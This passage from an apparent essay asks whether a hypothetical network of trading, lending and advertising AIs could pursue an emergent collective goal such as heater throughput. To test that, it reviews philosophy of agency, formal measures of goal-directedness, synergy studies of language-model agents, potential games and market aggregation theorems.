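The loop in the heater example seems to depend on profit. Posts raise sales, the makers use the income to pay their trade association subscriptions, and the association renews its contract for the content AI. Testing whether throughput, the number of heaters sold, also matters requires a case in which profit rises and throughput falls. Suppose local makers sell 60,000 heaters a year and importers sell 40,000. The association's posts help persuade the government to keep imports out, and the local makers then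 sell 80,000 at a higher price. Their profits rise, but the total number of heaters sold falls by a fifth. If the association keeps paying for the posts, the explanation is profit rather than throughput.

### Parts that serve one end

Biologists face a similar question when they describe an animal as trying to survive and reproduce. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that this description is justified only where there is unity of purpose, meaning that the animal's evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. Eyes, legs and stomach have different jobs, but they complement one another. The case is weaker when parts of the animal serve conflicting ends. For example, some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that gets into about 90% of their offspring instead of the usual half, even though mice with two copies often die or are sterile.

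The finance-persuasion network has far more internal conflict than a mouse. A trading AI can profit from the collapse of the heater makers by betting against their shares, whereas a mouse's heart gains nothing from the mouse's death. Makers of insulation may also pay for posts supporting the limit on outdoor heating that the heater association opposes. But the amount of conflict depends on which flow we measure. If two heater makers each spend $1 million on advertisements that only take customers from each other, the total number of heaters sold doesn't change, but the advertisements add $2 million to the money changing hands.

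Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025) describes a real case in which parts of a system work against each other. As its author Scott Alexander understands the situation, some groups in San Francisco build shelters for homeless people while others try to prevent the police from forcing people into them. The conflict prolongs homelessness, but Alexander thinks that concluding the whole system exists to preserve homelessness makes events harder to understand, because each group is doing what it says it does. Unity of purpose is presumably a matter of degree, since even healthy animals have some internal conflict, but these groups have very little unity.

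### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The initials in Alexander's title stand for "the purpose of a system is what it does", a maxim of the management consultant Stafford Beer. Beer used it in a 1979 book, *The Heart of Enterprise*. In an address published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he said it stood for "bald fact", which he considered a better starting point than good intentions. He meant it to correct managers who defend a failing arrangement by repeating what it is supposed to achieve. Some later writers read it more strongly. Dash (2024), for example, recommends in *Systems* starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are exactly what it was designed to produce.

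If the maxim were literally true, the finance-persuasion network would have throughput as its purpose as soon as throughput rose, and heating computer rooms would be another of its purposes. Alexander raised a similar objection in an April 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients doesn't aim to cure only two-thirds, and that New York's buses don't run in order to emit carbon dioxide. He also found that people who quote the maxim tend to choose the effect they like least and call it the aim. In a follow-up post, he noted that some critics of American criminal justice use the maxim to conclude that the system exists to oppress black people, while others use it to conclude that the system exists to let criminals go free.

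His best argument is that identifying a group's goal helps predict its behaviour. If the hospital's cure rate were about to rise to 70%, nobody there would accept a plan to bring it back to 66%. The goal of curing as many patients as possible predicts how the staff respond to proposals, while the goal of curing 66% doesn't. A goal can predict behaviour even when the system usually fails to reach it. Iran's intelligence service often fails to keep Israeli agents out, but anyone who knows it has this aim will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages.

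One of Alexander's readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would switch to an option that had the good effect without the bad one. This test works quite well for the heater makers. Suppose a firm earns $50 on each of 10,000 cheap heaters, or $500,000, and its pricing AI finds that it could earn $150 on each of 4,000 durable ones, or $600,000. If it and the AIs at other firms switch, high output was only a side effect of seeking profit. Alexander doubted that the question always has an answer, because a charity's board might agree to a switch that its chief executive would refuse. In a network with no central decision, one can still observe what each member does when the option appears.

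Alexander did accept that it makes sense to talk about the purpose of an undesigned system with no humans in it. He was replying to a reader who described systems that adapt to interference and continue towards the same result. Beer's maxim is much more defensible if "what it does" includes how the system responds to interference.

### Too many goals for the same behaviour

Interference narrows the range of possible goals but doesn't reduce it to one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that always runs towards a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. Replacing the cheese with other food would rule out some of these goals, but a more detailed goal can always fit the same results. For example, a network that raises throughput and one that does so only while interest rates are below 10% will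 behave identically until rates reach 10%.

Looking inside the AIs may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a goal has no unique signature inside a system, because many different arrangements can implement it. The experiment is narrow, though. Giving the networks fresh examples to sort would probably show quite quickly which task each had learned, so the result is mainly a reason to test behaviour as well as inspect internals.

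Dennett accepted that the choice between goals may sometimes have no answer. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who use different accounts of Ella's beliefs and desires to predict what she will do. Both are usually right, but they disagree in some important cases, and each treats their own misses as noise. There may be no deeper fact that makes one account the true one. Similarly, one analyst might predict the finance-persuasion network well by assuming that it seeks throughput, and another by assuming that it seeks profit. The throughput assumption would fail for companies that buy rivals to close their factories, and the profit assumption for companies that grow for years at a loss. A regulator could rely on both accounts when they agree, and otherwise use the one with the better record on that kind of decision.

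A worse problem is that some goals fit any behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock, and that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Mathematically, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since no choice scores better than another. Rajcic and Søgaard add the example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it runs, and so seems to seek black holes perfectly. In the same way, a network of AIs would seem to have the goal of using electricity, because it uses electricity whatever it does.

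*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests excluding such goals by attributing beliefs and desires only where this connects episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A working thermostat fails this test because the same simple mechanism explains every occasion on which it turns on the heating. The network would pass if throughput recovered through easier credit after one disturbance, lower prices after another and unpaid endorsements after a third, since these responses have little in common apart from their result. Mathematical definitions of a non-trivial agent are attempts to make the same exclusion exact.

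### Where the network begins and ends

Before anyone can test the network, they have to decide what belongs to it. Abel and colleagues argue that this choice is up to the observer. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each part of this definition depends on a reference frame, a set of decisions the observer makes beforehand. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether a system adapts is also open to choice, since a program that always gives the same answer to the same input adapts to its inputs in one sense but follows a fixed rule in another.

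The network's boundary matters in the patio-heater example. Suppose that throughput falls after a cap on advertising, and managers at the heater makers then pay celebrities to recommend heaters until throughput recovers. The network restored its own throughput if it includes the companies and their managers, but not if it includes only the AIs. Suppose instead that the central bank responded to the fall in sales by cutting interest rates. An observer could include the central bank too, but then part of the network has an official duty to support the economy, so the goal is no longer one that nobody set.

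*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper looks instead at how a system processes information from outside, and reserves agency for the highest of three classes of processing. This might settle whether a particular AI is an agent, but to apply it to a group, someone would first have to decide which AIs, people and banks make up the system.

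A defender of collective goals can accept that they depend on the frame and still hold that they are objective. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both are facts. Likewise, once researchers have fixed which AIs count, which flow they will measure and how they will interfere, they cannot choose the result. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide it, which would make some frames better than others.

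Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to treating goals as useful working assumptions, though they deny that anyone can measure goals objectively. They ask researchers to state what their models assume, and they would rather watch many agents interact in a realistic simulation to see which behaviour persists as the constraints change. They recognise that such a simulation may go out of date as people find new uses for AI, but researchers can use it to try several boundaries for the group, holding everything outside each one fixed. If throughput recovers from the advertising cap only when the simulated central bank is free to cut interest rates, then the bank is restoring it, not the AIs.

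## Formal tests for a collective goal

Once researchers have decided which AIs belong to a network, they can try to calculate how well a goal predicts its behaviour. Some methods need only a record of what the network did. Others need researchers to change something and watch the response, which is more informative but much harder outside a laboratory.

### Measures for a single agent

The earliest of these methods dealt with one system at a time. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) studies an object that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. It compares describing the object as an agent trying to reach the red balloon with describing it as a device that follows a table giving its next move in each situation, such as turning left at a wall. Both kinds of description start with a probability of 50%, and whichever predicts the moves better gains probability.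 By the same reasoning, it doesn't help to say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because that leaves the stone's curved path unexplained, while Newton's laws predict it directly. But for the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the program's internal numbers. The method needs only a record of behaviour, though in practice it can find only goals that the researchers thought to include.

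*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. If discounts stopped attracting customers, a pricing AI that was an agent would stop offering them, while a program with a fixed discount would keep offering it. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see how the system responds when the effect of discounts changes.

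*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone guessing at random gives each turn a probability of 50%. Someone who assumes the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes gives the turn towards the cheese 80%. The score is the average increase, from the first prediction to the second, in the natural logarithm of the probability given to the turn the mouse took. Here it is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

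The score falls when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then weaker evidence that anything was aiming at it. In a growing economy, for example, total sales rise in most years, so rising sales are weak evidence that a network is aiming to increase them.

The method can also make a means look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as strongly directed at the step as at the outcome. An advertising AI with a fixed budget affects its owner's profit only through sales. It will therefore appear to pursue sales at least as strongly as profit, and an observer could easily mistake it for part of a network that pursues throughput. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to change how sales affect profit. MacDermott and colleagues' method also requires trying different policies in the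 system's environment, which nobody can do with a national economy.

More recent work combines such tests with inspection of a system's internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent, built on the language model GPT-OSS-20B, that navigates small grids. The agent mostly ignored changes irrelevant to its goal, although objects that merely looked like goals could bias it. Its internal states were consistent with pursuing a goal. None of this work covers groups whose members have different information and aims.

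### One imagined agent in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues extended the approach to groups. They compare a detailed model that contains every member with a simple model that represents the group as one imagined agent. The group counts as a collective agent if the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that the two models produce the same results even after researchers intervene.

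Suppose a regulator makes banks charge heater makers more for credit. In the detailed model, researchers change the rule for each lending AI, work out what every other AI then does, and add up the heaters sold. In the simple model, they translate the new rule into a single change, such as "credit costs 10% more", and let the imagined agent respond. Both models must give the same number of heaters sold, for this and every other intervention the researchers have chosen to consider. A stronger version of the test also requires every possible change to the simple model to correspond to some change in the detailed one.

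The imagined agent must be rational, meaning that it chooses a best response in every situation the model allows, including ones that have never happened. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected score, given how everyone else behaves and how the world works.

A system can pass even this test with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy also differs between at least two situations. This definition excludes the thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, but not a system that has such a goal and changes its policy for no good reason. Researchers still have to propose a goal that some outcomes satisfy better than others.

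Giving every member the same goal isn't enough to make a collective agent. Suppose an advertising AI and a pricing AI both work to maximise the profit of one heater maker. The company earns $2 million if both favour durable heaters, $1 million if both favour cheap ones, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both decisions would always choose durable heaters. But if both AIs already favour cheap ones, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there, and a model that treats them as a single agent would then predict the wrong choice. Jørgensen and colleagues show, in their version of this example, that this problem doesn't arise if each AI correctly expects the other to respond to its choice.

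### The actor and the critic

A group can also pursue something that none of its members is trying to maximise. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of the actor-critic method, a well-known way to train AI systems. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Together they pursue reward, but neither is scored on it. The critic is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's score is the critic's prediction.

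Suppose the actor chooses between a plain advertisement, which makes a shop busy on 20% of days, and a bright one, which makes it busy on 70%. A busy day earns the reward with 90% probability and a quiet day with 10%. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.26 for the plain advertisement and 0.66 for the bright one, so the actor chooses the bright one. If the owner then reverses the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the plain one. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices.

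Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, in a model with one decision between two actions, the match holds whatever the probabilities are. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested treating the pair as one agent, but hadn't shown why this was legitimate. Treating them as one agent matters for safety because, when a standard method for finding a single agent's incentives is applied to the actor and the critic separately, neither appears to have a reason to influence how busy the shop is, although the pair clearly does.

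Unlike the finance-persuasion network, this actor-critic pair has a goal that somebody set, because the designer chose the reward and had the critic learn to predict it. The simple model leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone replaced the critic with an inaccurate one. The actor would follow the bad predictions, and the pair would stop pursuing the reward.

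### When the parts do not adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that if no member would change its policy in response to changes elsewhere, the group can't be a non-trivial agent either.

A member with a fixed policy can still react to events. For example, a program might cut its price by 5% whenever sales fall. Its policy is fixed because it would keep doing this even if lower prices began to deter customers. Many such programs might restore sales after a cap on advertising reduced them, much as a thermostat restores a temperature. We could then predict the group's behavior from the objective of keeping sales up, even though the group wouldn't be an agent in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense.

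The proof also requires the simple model to keep every distinction in what the members observe. Suppose the model records only average sales across a city, while each program reacts to sales in its own shop. If sales move from one district to another, the group may respond differently to the same average, and so seem to have adapted even though no program has.

A company could use this result as a safeguard by freezing its AIs' policies. But it offers little reassurance about the heater network, whose AIs keep learning from their results. The whole theory also covers only settled outcomes, in which each policy is a best response to the others. AIs that learn at the same time may never settle, because each keeps adjusting to the others' changes.

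### Five countries that vote

Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to measure how closely a group resembles a single agent. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens are divided among five countries, and each country votes on how much pollution to allow. Citizens benefit up to a point from their own country's pollution but suffer from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a publicity campaign might, and calculated the resulting votes. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into new preferences for five imagined agents, one for each country, using 1,000 sets of changes for training and another 500 for testing.

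They compared three voting systems. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. In median voting, the country chooses the middle of the levels that citizens prefer. Under a random dictator, it follows the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen. The baseline in the table is a forecast that the changes will have no effect, and the errors are averages summed over the five countries.

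| Voting system | Error of the baseline | Error of the single-agent model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result mainly checks the method, since the mathematics already guarantees that a country using this system acts like one agent. The random dictator's result is harder to interpret. Once chance has picked the dictator, the country follows that person's preferences and so behaves exactly like an agent, but its preferences change with every draw. A group probably needs a stable goal before a single-agent model of it becomes useful.

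The good result for median voting is weaker evidence than it looks. Each imagined country has a setting for how much it values pollution, and some choice of five settings will exactly reproduce any five pollution levels. A flexible enough neural network could therefore fit any voting system whose results depend predictably on citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries behave like agents. A stricter test would change only foreign citizens' preferences, keep the home country's setting fixed, and check whether the model predicts the home country's reaction. Jørgensen and colleagues used changes of this kind to estimate part of their model, so testing it on new ones would be a natural next step.

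Causal abstraction has a similar problem when researchers use it to study the inside of a single AI. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to untrained models with random settings. Many researchers allow only linear translations, which are much less flexible. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even these can combine unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

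Jørgensen and colleagues place no general limit on the translation, because they think the right limits depend on the case. Anyone applying their method to the heater network would therefore be wise to fix the translation in advance, or at least to test it on kinds of intervention not used to learn it.

### Information that only the group carries

Researchers who can't model every member can still look for signs of joint behaviour in records of what the members did. One sign is synergy, which is information about the future that several parts carry only jointly. For example, if a lamp lights up only when exactly one of its two switches is on, you can work out whether it is lit from the positions of both switches, but one position alone gives you no information. Redundant information, by contrast, is carried by each of several parts, like the temperature shown by two thermometers in one room.

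Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 157 and all ten agents always make the same guess, the total may jump between 150 and 160 forever, because ten equal whole numbers can't add up to 157. The group could win if three agents guessed 15 and seven guessed 16.

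Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who works on quantum computers. The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

One of Riedl's measures takes the information that the group's current error gives about its next error, then subtracts the information that each agent's guess gives on its own. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the current error provides 0.5 bits and ten guesses provide 0.03 bits each, the score is 0.2, which indicates synergy. If the agents all move together and each guess provides 0.1 bits, the score is −0.5. A negative score is inconclusive because the calculation can subtract much the same information ten times,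 as it does here. Riedl also measured the synergy between pairs of agents and how well groups of three predicted the next error.

Chance can produce apparent synergy, especially in short games, so Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, which destroys any stable roles. Another rearranges blocks of rounds, which disrupts how guesses influence one another over time. Real synergy should be stronger in the original data than in the shuffled data.

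Success rates didn't differ significantly among the three prompts. On the measure based on the group's error, the typical score was above zero for all three, but only about 3.5% of individual groups showed a significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence was stronger for pairs of agents, where about 32% of groups showed significant synergy. Agents with personas differed more consistently from one another than agents with the plain prompt did, and those with the theory-of-mind prompt differed most. Sets of three agents predicted the next error better than in the shuffled data only with the theory-of-mind prompt, and even then they added little to the best pair's prediction.

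Some of these findings depend on the method. Riedl's main analysis sorted the guesses into two categories. In a check with three categories, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones without significant pair synergy after a simple correction for trends over time. After a stricter correction, which removed what simple independent guessers would have done, they were the only ones with significant pair synergy.

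Reliably detecting synergy would show that the agents' behaviour is integrated, but not that the group has a goal. The lamp and its switches have perfect synergy without having a goal. Riedl calls synergy a structural property and notes that it can arise in very simple systems. His groups do have a goal, but it is written in every agent's prompt.

A group could also have a robust goal with very little synergy. If ten lending AIs can each make the others' loans, this redundancy could keep the heater network's sales up after any one of them failed. In Riedl's game, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

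Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. This would make such claims possible to refute, but researchers must still decide what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and how far ahead, and which of several incompatible definitions of redundancy to use. With six or more parts, the full calculation becomes unmanageable, so researchers use pairs or summaries instead and may miss synergy among larger groups. Riedl and Rosas ask them to report these choices and try alternatives. They also warn that synergy in passively recorded data doesn't establish causation, which requires changing the system and preferably randomizing the changes.

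### Four checks for a collective goal

None of these methods is ready for anything as large as the finance-persuasion network. But they suggest four checks, which are easier to apply to smaller groups.

| Check | Data that an outside observer would usually lack |
|---|---|
| Does the goal predict how the network responds to intervention? | A similar network that escaped the intervention, and a log of other changes made at the same time |
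| Does the network re-route when someone removes a part? | Records of which AIs or people took over the missing part's work |
| Does a model of the collective beat a model of the parts? | Each AI's policy and the information it receives |
| Is the goal absent from the members? | Instructions, reward rules, and trials of each AI alone |

The most useful intervention in the heater network would break the link between sales and profit. Suppose makers earn $50 on each heater, and the government introduces a fee of $60 per heater that they can't pass on to customers. Every sale now loses $10. If the network's goal is throughput, sales should recover anyway, perhaps because lending AIs give new loans to makers that sell at a loss. If the AIs are seeking profit, sales should collapse. Researchers should write down the prediction beforehand, because they can always find some goal that fits the result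 afterwards.

An outage that took the advertising AIs offline for a month would show whether the network can re-route. A recovery in sales wouldn't be enough to establish a goal, though, because a river also flows around a boulder without having a goal. The recovery would be stronger evidence if the throughput hypothesis had predicted its size.

A complete and accurate model of the parts would always predict at least as well as a model of the collective, because it leaves nothing out, so the fair comparison is between models of similar complexity. Suppose that over ten interventions the throughput model's predictions of total sales are off by 4% on average, while those of an equally simple model of the parts, with one profit-seeking AI of each type, are off by 3%. There would then be no reason to attribute a goal to the network itself. An outsider who can't see the AIs' policies will probably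 build a poor model of the parts, which makes the collective goal seem better supported than it is.

Researchers have often skipped the fourth check. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that agents in well-known social simulations had cooperative objectives. One such simulation, with 10,000 agents, produced large-scale political polarisation. The actor and the critic pass the check, since neither maximises the reward, but their designer chose the goal. Showing that nobody set a goal therefore requires examining the designers' aims as well as the members' scores.

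In the heater network, one member's score could easily contain a hidden throughput goal, for example if a trading AI's owner earns a commission on every trade. Agents that run on the same language model might also share a tendency that isn't in any of their instructions. METR was able to examine the agents' reasoning after one of the 2026 incidents, but those agents belonged to a single company. An investigator of the heater network would need records from most of its many owners, some of whom are competitors.

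## Mathematical results: what self-interested parts can jointly maximise

If we know what every member of a group wants, we can sometimes work out what the group will do without observing it. Economists and mathematicians have proved that in certain kinds of group, members who act only for themselves must together raise or lower a single quantity, possibly one that none of them cares about. But these proofs need strict assumptions, and other theorems show that a market or a vote need not behave like one consistent chooser.

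### Four drivers and two roads

Suppose four drivers travel to work each morning by one of two roads. The trip on Road A takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, so if three drivers use it, each takes 3 minutes. Road B is long but never congested, and always takes 3.5 minutes. Each driver cares only about their own travel time.

If all four start on road B, one will switch to A and pay 1. Another will follow and pay 2, then a third will pay 3. The last driver stays on B, because joining A would cost 4. Nobody can now gain by switching alone, so the drivers have reached a Nash equilibrium.

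| Drivers on road A | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |

The drivers minimise the number in the last column, not their total cost. That number is what the total would be if the drivers joined road A one at a time and each driver's cost were fixed on arrival. With three drivers on A, it is 1 + 2 + 3, plus 3.5 for the driver on B, or 9.5. The actual total cost is lowest with two drivers on A. The third driver to switch saves 0.5 but adds 1 to the cost of each of the two already there.

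This number is a potential function, which means that when one driver switches roads, it changes by exactly as much as that driver's own cost. When the third driver moves to A, for example, their cost falls from 3.5 to 3 and the potential falls from 10 to 9.5. Every selfish move therefore lowers the potential, and the drivers stop when no single move can lower it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that a potential exists whenever the cost of each road, or other shared resource, depends only on how many people use it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory of these "potential games" in 1996 and proved that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game of the kind Rosenthal studied.

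Minimising the potential counts as a collective goal because it predicts how the drivers respond to interference. If the police order one driver off road A, a driver on B will gain by taking the empty place, so A will soon have three drivers again, though perhaps not the same three. If the city improves road B so that its cost falls to 2.5, the potential is lowest with two drivers on A, and one driver will move from A to B. The goal is also emergent, since no driver needs to know about it.

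A toll can change what the drivers jointly minimise, even though each remains selfish. Suppose the city charges each driver on A one unit for every other driver there. Two drivers on A then pay 3 each, including the toll. A third would pay 5 on A, so that driver stays on B. With this toll, the potential equals the total cost of travel, so the drivers now minimise that total.

### Heater makers that maximise advertising

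Yildiz (2024) notes in *Potential Games* that players in such games respond to incentives as though they shared a single payoff, called the potential, even when their interests conflict considerably. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the two heater makers face when they both advertise and both end up poorer. Each firm gains $2 million by starting to advertise, whatever its rival does, so the potential is $2 million times the number of firms that advertise. The two firms provably maximise this potential, and so the number of firms advertising, even though their joint profit falls from $20 million to $14 million.

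But if the government taxed each advertiser $3 million, a firm that started advertising would lose $1 million instead of gaining $2 million, and the pair would minimise advertising. A potential is calculated from the players' payoffs, so it changes when the payoffs change. An outage doesn't change the payoffs, so a fee on each heater is a better test of the network's goal.

### Why potentials are exceptional

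*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) splits the players' payoffs into parts, each of which depends on the choices of a particular set of players. It shows that the game has an exact potential if and only if, within each part, all the players whose choices matter receive the same payoff. The four drivers meet this condition because any two drivers on road A slow each other down equally. If one of them drove a lorry that added 2 to each car's cost, while each car added only 1 to the lorry's, the game would have no exact potential. It would still have a looser kind, in which the lorry's costs count double.

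Sometimes self-interested parts don't jointly maximise even a looser kind of quantity. Suppose a market leader and a challenger each choose between a cosy and a modern style of advertisement. The leader earns more when the styles match, and the challenger earns more when they differ. If both start with the cosy style, the challenger gains by going modern, the leader gains by following, the challenger gains by returning to cosy, and the leader gains by following again. Every move benefits the firm that makes it, yet both firms end up where they started. A quantity that rose at every step couldn't return to its original value, so no single quantity increases with every move.

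Loops like this become common as groups grow. If we chose payoffs at random for two firms with two options each, one game in eight would contain a loop. With three firms, about 55% would. Games with an exact potential are much rarer than games without loops, because the gains and losses around every closed sequence of moves must cancel exactly, and random numbers almost never do. Real payoffs aren't random, and some markets resemble the road example quite closely, but we should check whether a group has a potential rather than assume it does.

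Even when a potential exists, the players may fail to minimise it if they all move at once. Four drivers on road B can each see that road A is empty and would cost only 1. If they all switch at once, the cost to each is 4, and they may all switch back the next day. Fast trading or pricing AIs that react to the same information could have this problem.

The finance-persuasion network contains both kinds of relationship. A lending AI and an advertising AI can each earn more when the other expands, because credit pays for advertisements and advertisements help borrowers repay. A network of only these two would probably have a potential, at least of the looser kind. But a trading AI and a pricing AI are more like the leader and the challenger, because the trading AI profits by predicting the pricing AI's next move, while the pricing AI's owner gains when it is unpredictable. Nobody has shown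 that a network containing both relationships has a potential, let alone that the potential would be throughput.

### What a competitive market maximises

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved a similar result for whole markets. He showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility (how well each person does by their own preferences), even if no buyer or seller cares about that sum. The result requires that everyone takes prices as given, every good that matters has a market, and nobody's choices affect other people except through prices.

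Each person's weight is larger the less an extra dollar is worth to them, so rich people usually count for more. Suppose one household spends $90,000 a year and another spends $10,000, and an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to the poorer one. If $1,000 moved from the richer household to the poorer one, the poorer household would gain about 8.5 times as much utility as the richer one lost. This would be a large improvement if both counted equally, but the market's weights count the richer household nine times as heavily, so the weighted sum falls slightly. A family that badly needs a heater but can hardly pay for one may therefore count for less in this sum than a family that wants a third heater for its terrace.

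The weights also change with people's incomes. If the government moved $20,000 from the richer household to the poorer one, the ratio of the weights would fall from 9:1 to 7:3, and the market would maximise the new sum. So the market always maximises some weighted sum, but it doesn't preserve any particular distribution of income. The sum is also not the same as throughput. If people would rather have a free afternoon than another heater, a competitive market will give them the afternoon and produce less.

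The finance-persuasion network breaks most of Negishi's conditions. Smoke from a factory harms neighbours who have no market where they can charge for it, and a large lender can move interest rates by itself. Persuasion is a more basic problem because the theorem takes people's preferences as given. An advertising AI that makes people want heaters changes the utilities that the market is supposed to add up, and a content AI that gets the city to drop its heating limit changes the market's rules.

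### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

A market may not behave like one large, consistent shopper, although Negishi's result might suggest that it does. In the following example, two households each have $10 to spend on fuel on Monday and another $10 on Tuesday. On Monday a bag of charcoal costs $2 and a bottle of gas costs $1, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
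| First household | 3 charcoal, 4 gas | 2 charcoal, 4 gas |
| Second household | 4 charcoal, 2 gas | 4 charcoal, 3 gas |
| Both together | 7 charcoal, 6 gas | 6 charcoal, 7 gas |

Each household's choices are consistent. The first could have afforded its Tuesday purchases on Monday but preferred something else, and on Tuesday its Monday purchases would have cost $11, more than it could spend. The same reasoning applies to the second. But together they buy more charcoal on the day it is expensive. A single shopper with $20 and steady tastes could not have made these combined purchases, because each day's basket would have cost only $19 on the other day, so the shopper would have had to prefer each basket to the other.

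In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that if there are at least as many consumers as goods, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, even when every consumer is perfectly rational. The main restrictions are that the value of what people buy must match the value of what they sell, that only relative prices matter, and that small price changes don't cause sudden jumps in demand. The theorem doesn't mean that real markets are usually chaotic. Total demand behaves like one person's if, for example, everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. But rich and poor households usually spend it differently, so a group's choices may be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent.

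In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described a similar problem with voting. Suppose the heater makers' association has three members, who must decide whether to spend its budget on advertisements, fighting the heating limit, or lobbying against imports.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | advertisements | heating limit | imports |
| Member 2 | heating limit | imports | advertisements |
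| Member 3 | imports | advertisements | heating limit |

A majority prefers advertisements to fighting the limit, another prefers fighting the limit to lobbying against imports, and another prefers lobbying against imports to advertisements. If the association votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. The chair, who sets the order of the votes, therefore decides the outcome, and an observer who tried to infer the association's goal from its decisions would mostly learn the chair's preferences.

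Such cycles aren't inevitable. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle occurs about 6% of the time. With a very large number of voters, this rises to about 9%. If the options lie on a single scale, such as how much pollution to allow, and every voter likes a level less the further it is from their favourite, an odd number of voters never produces a cycle. As with potentials, whether the group behaves like one chooser depends on how its members' preferences relate to each other.

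### Networks that learn to solve problems

The four drivers always end up with three on road A, but a larger potential game can have many equilibria, most of which may be poor. Watson, Mills and Buckley (2011), in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, found that selfish agents can learn to reach the best equilibria if they can also change their relationships.

In their model, every agent chooses one of two behaviours. A positive link between two agents means both do better if they match, and a negative link means both do better if they differ. One test had 100 agents in 20 groups of five, with links of strength 1 inside each group and 0.01 between groups. Each group soon agrees on a behaviour, after which the pull from other groups is too weak to make any member change. The network can therefore get stuck in any of about a million arrangements. Only the two in which all 100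 agents match give the highest total payoff.

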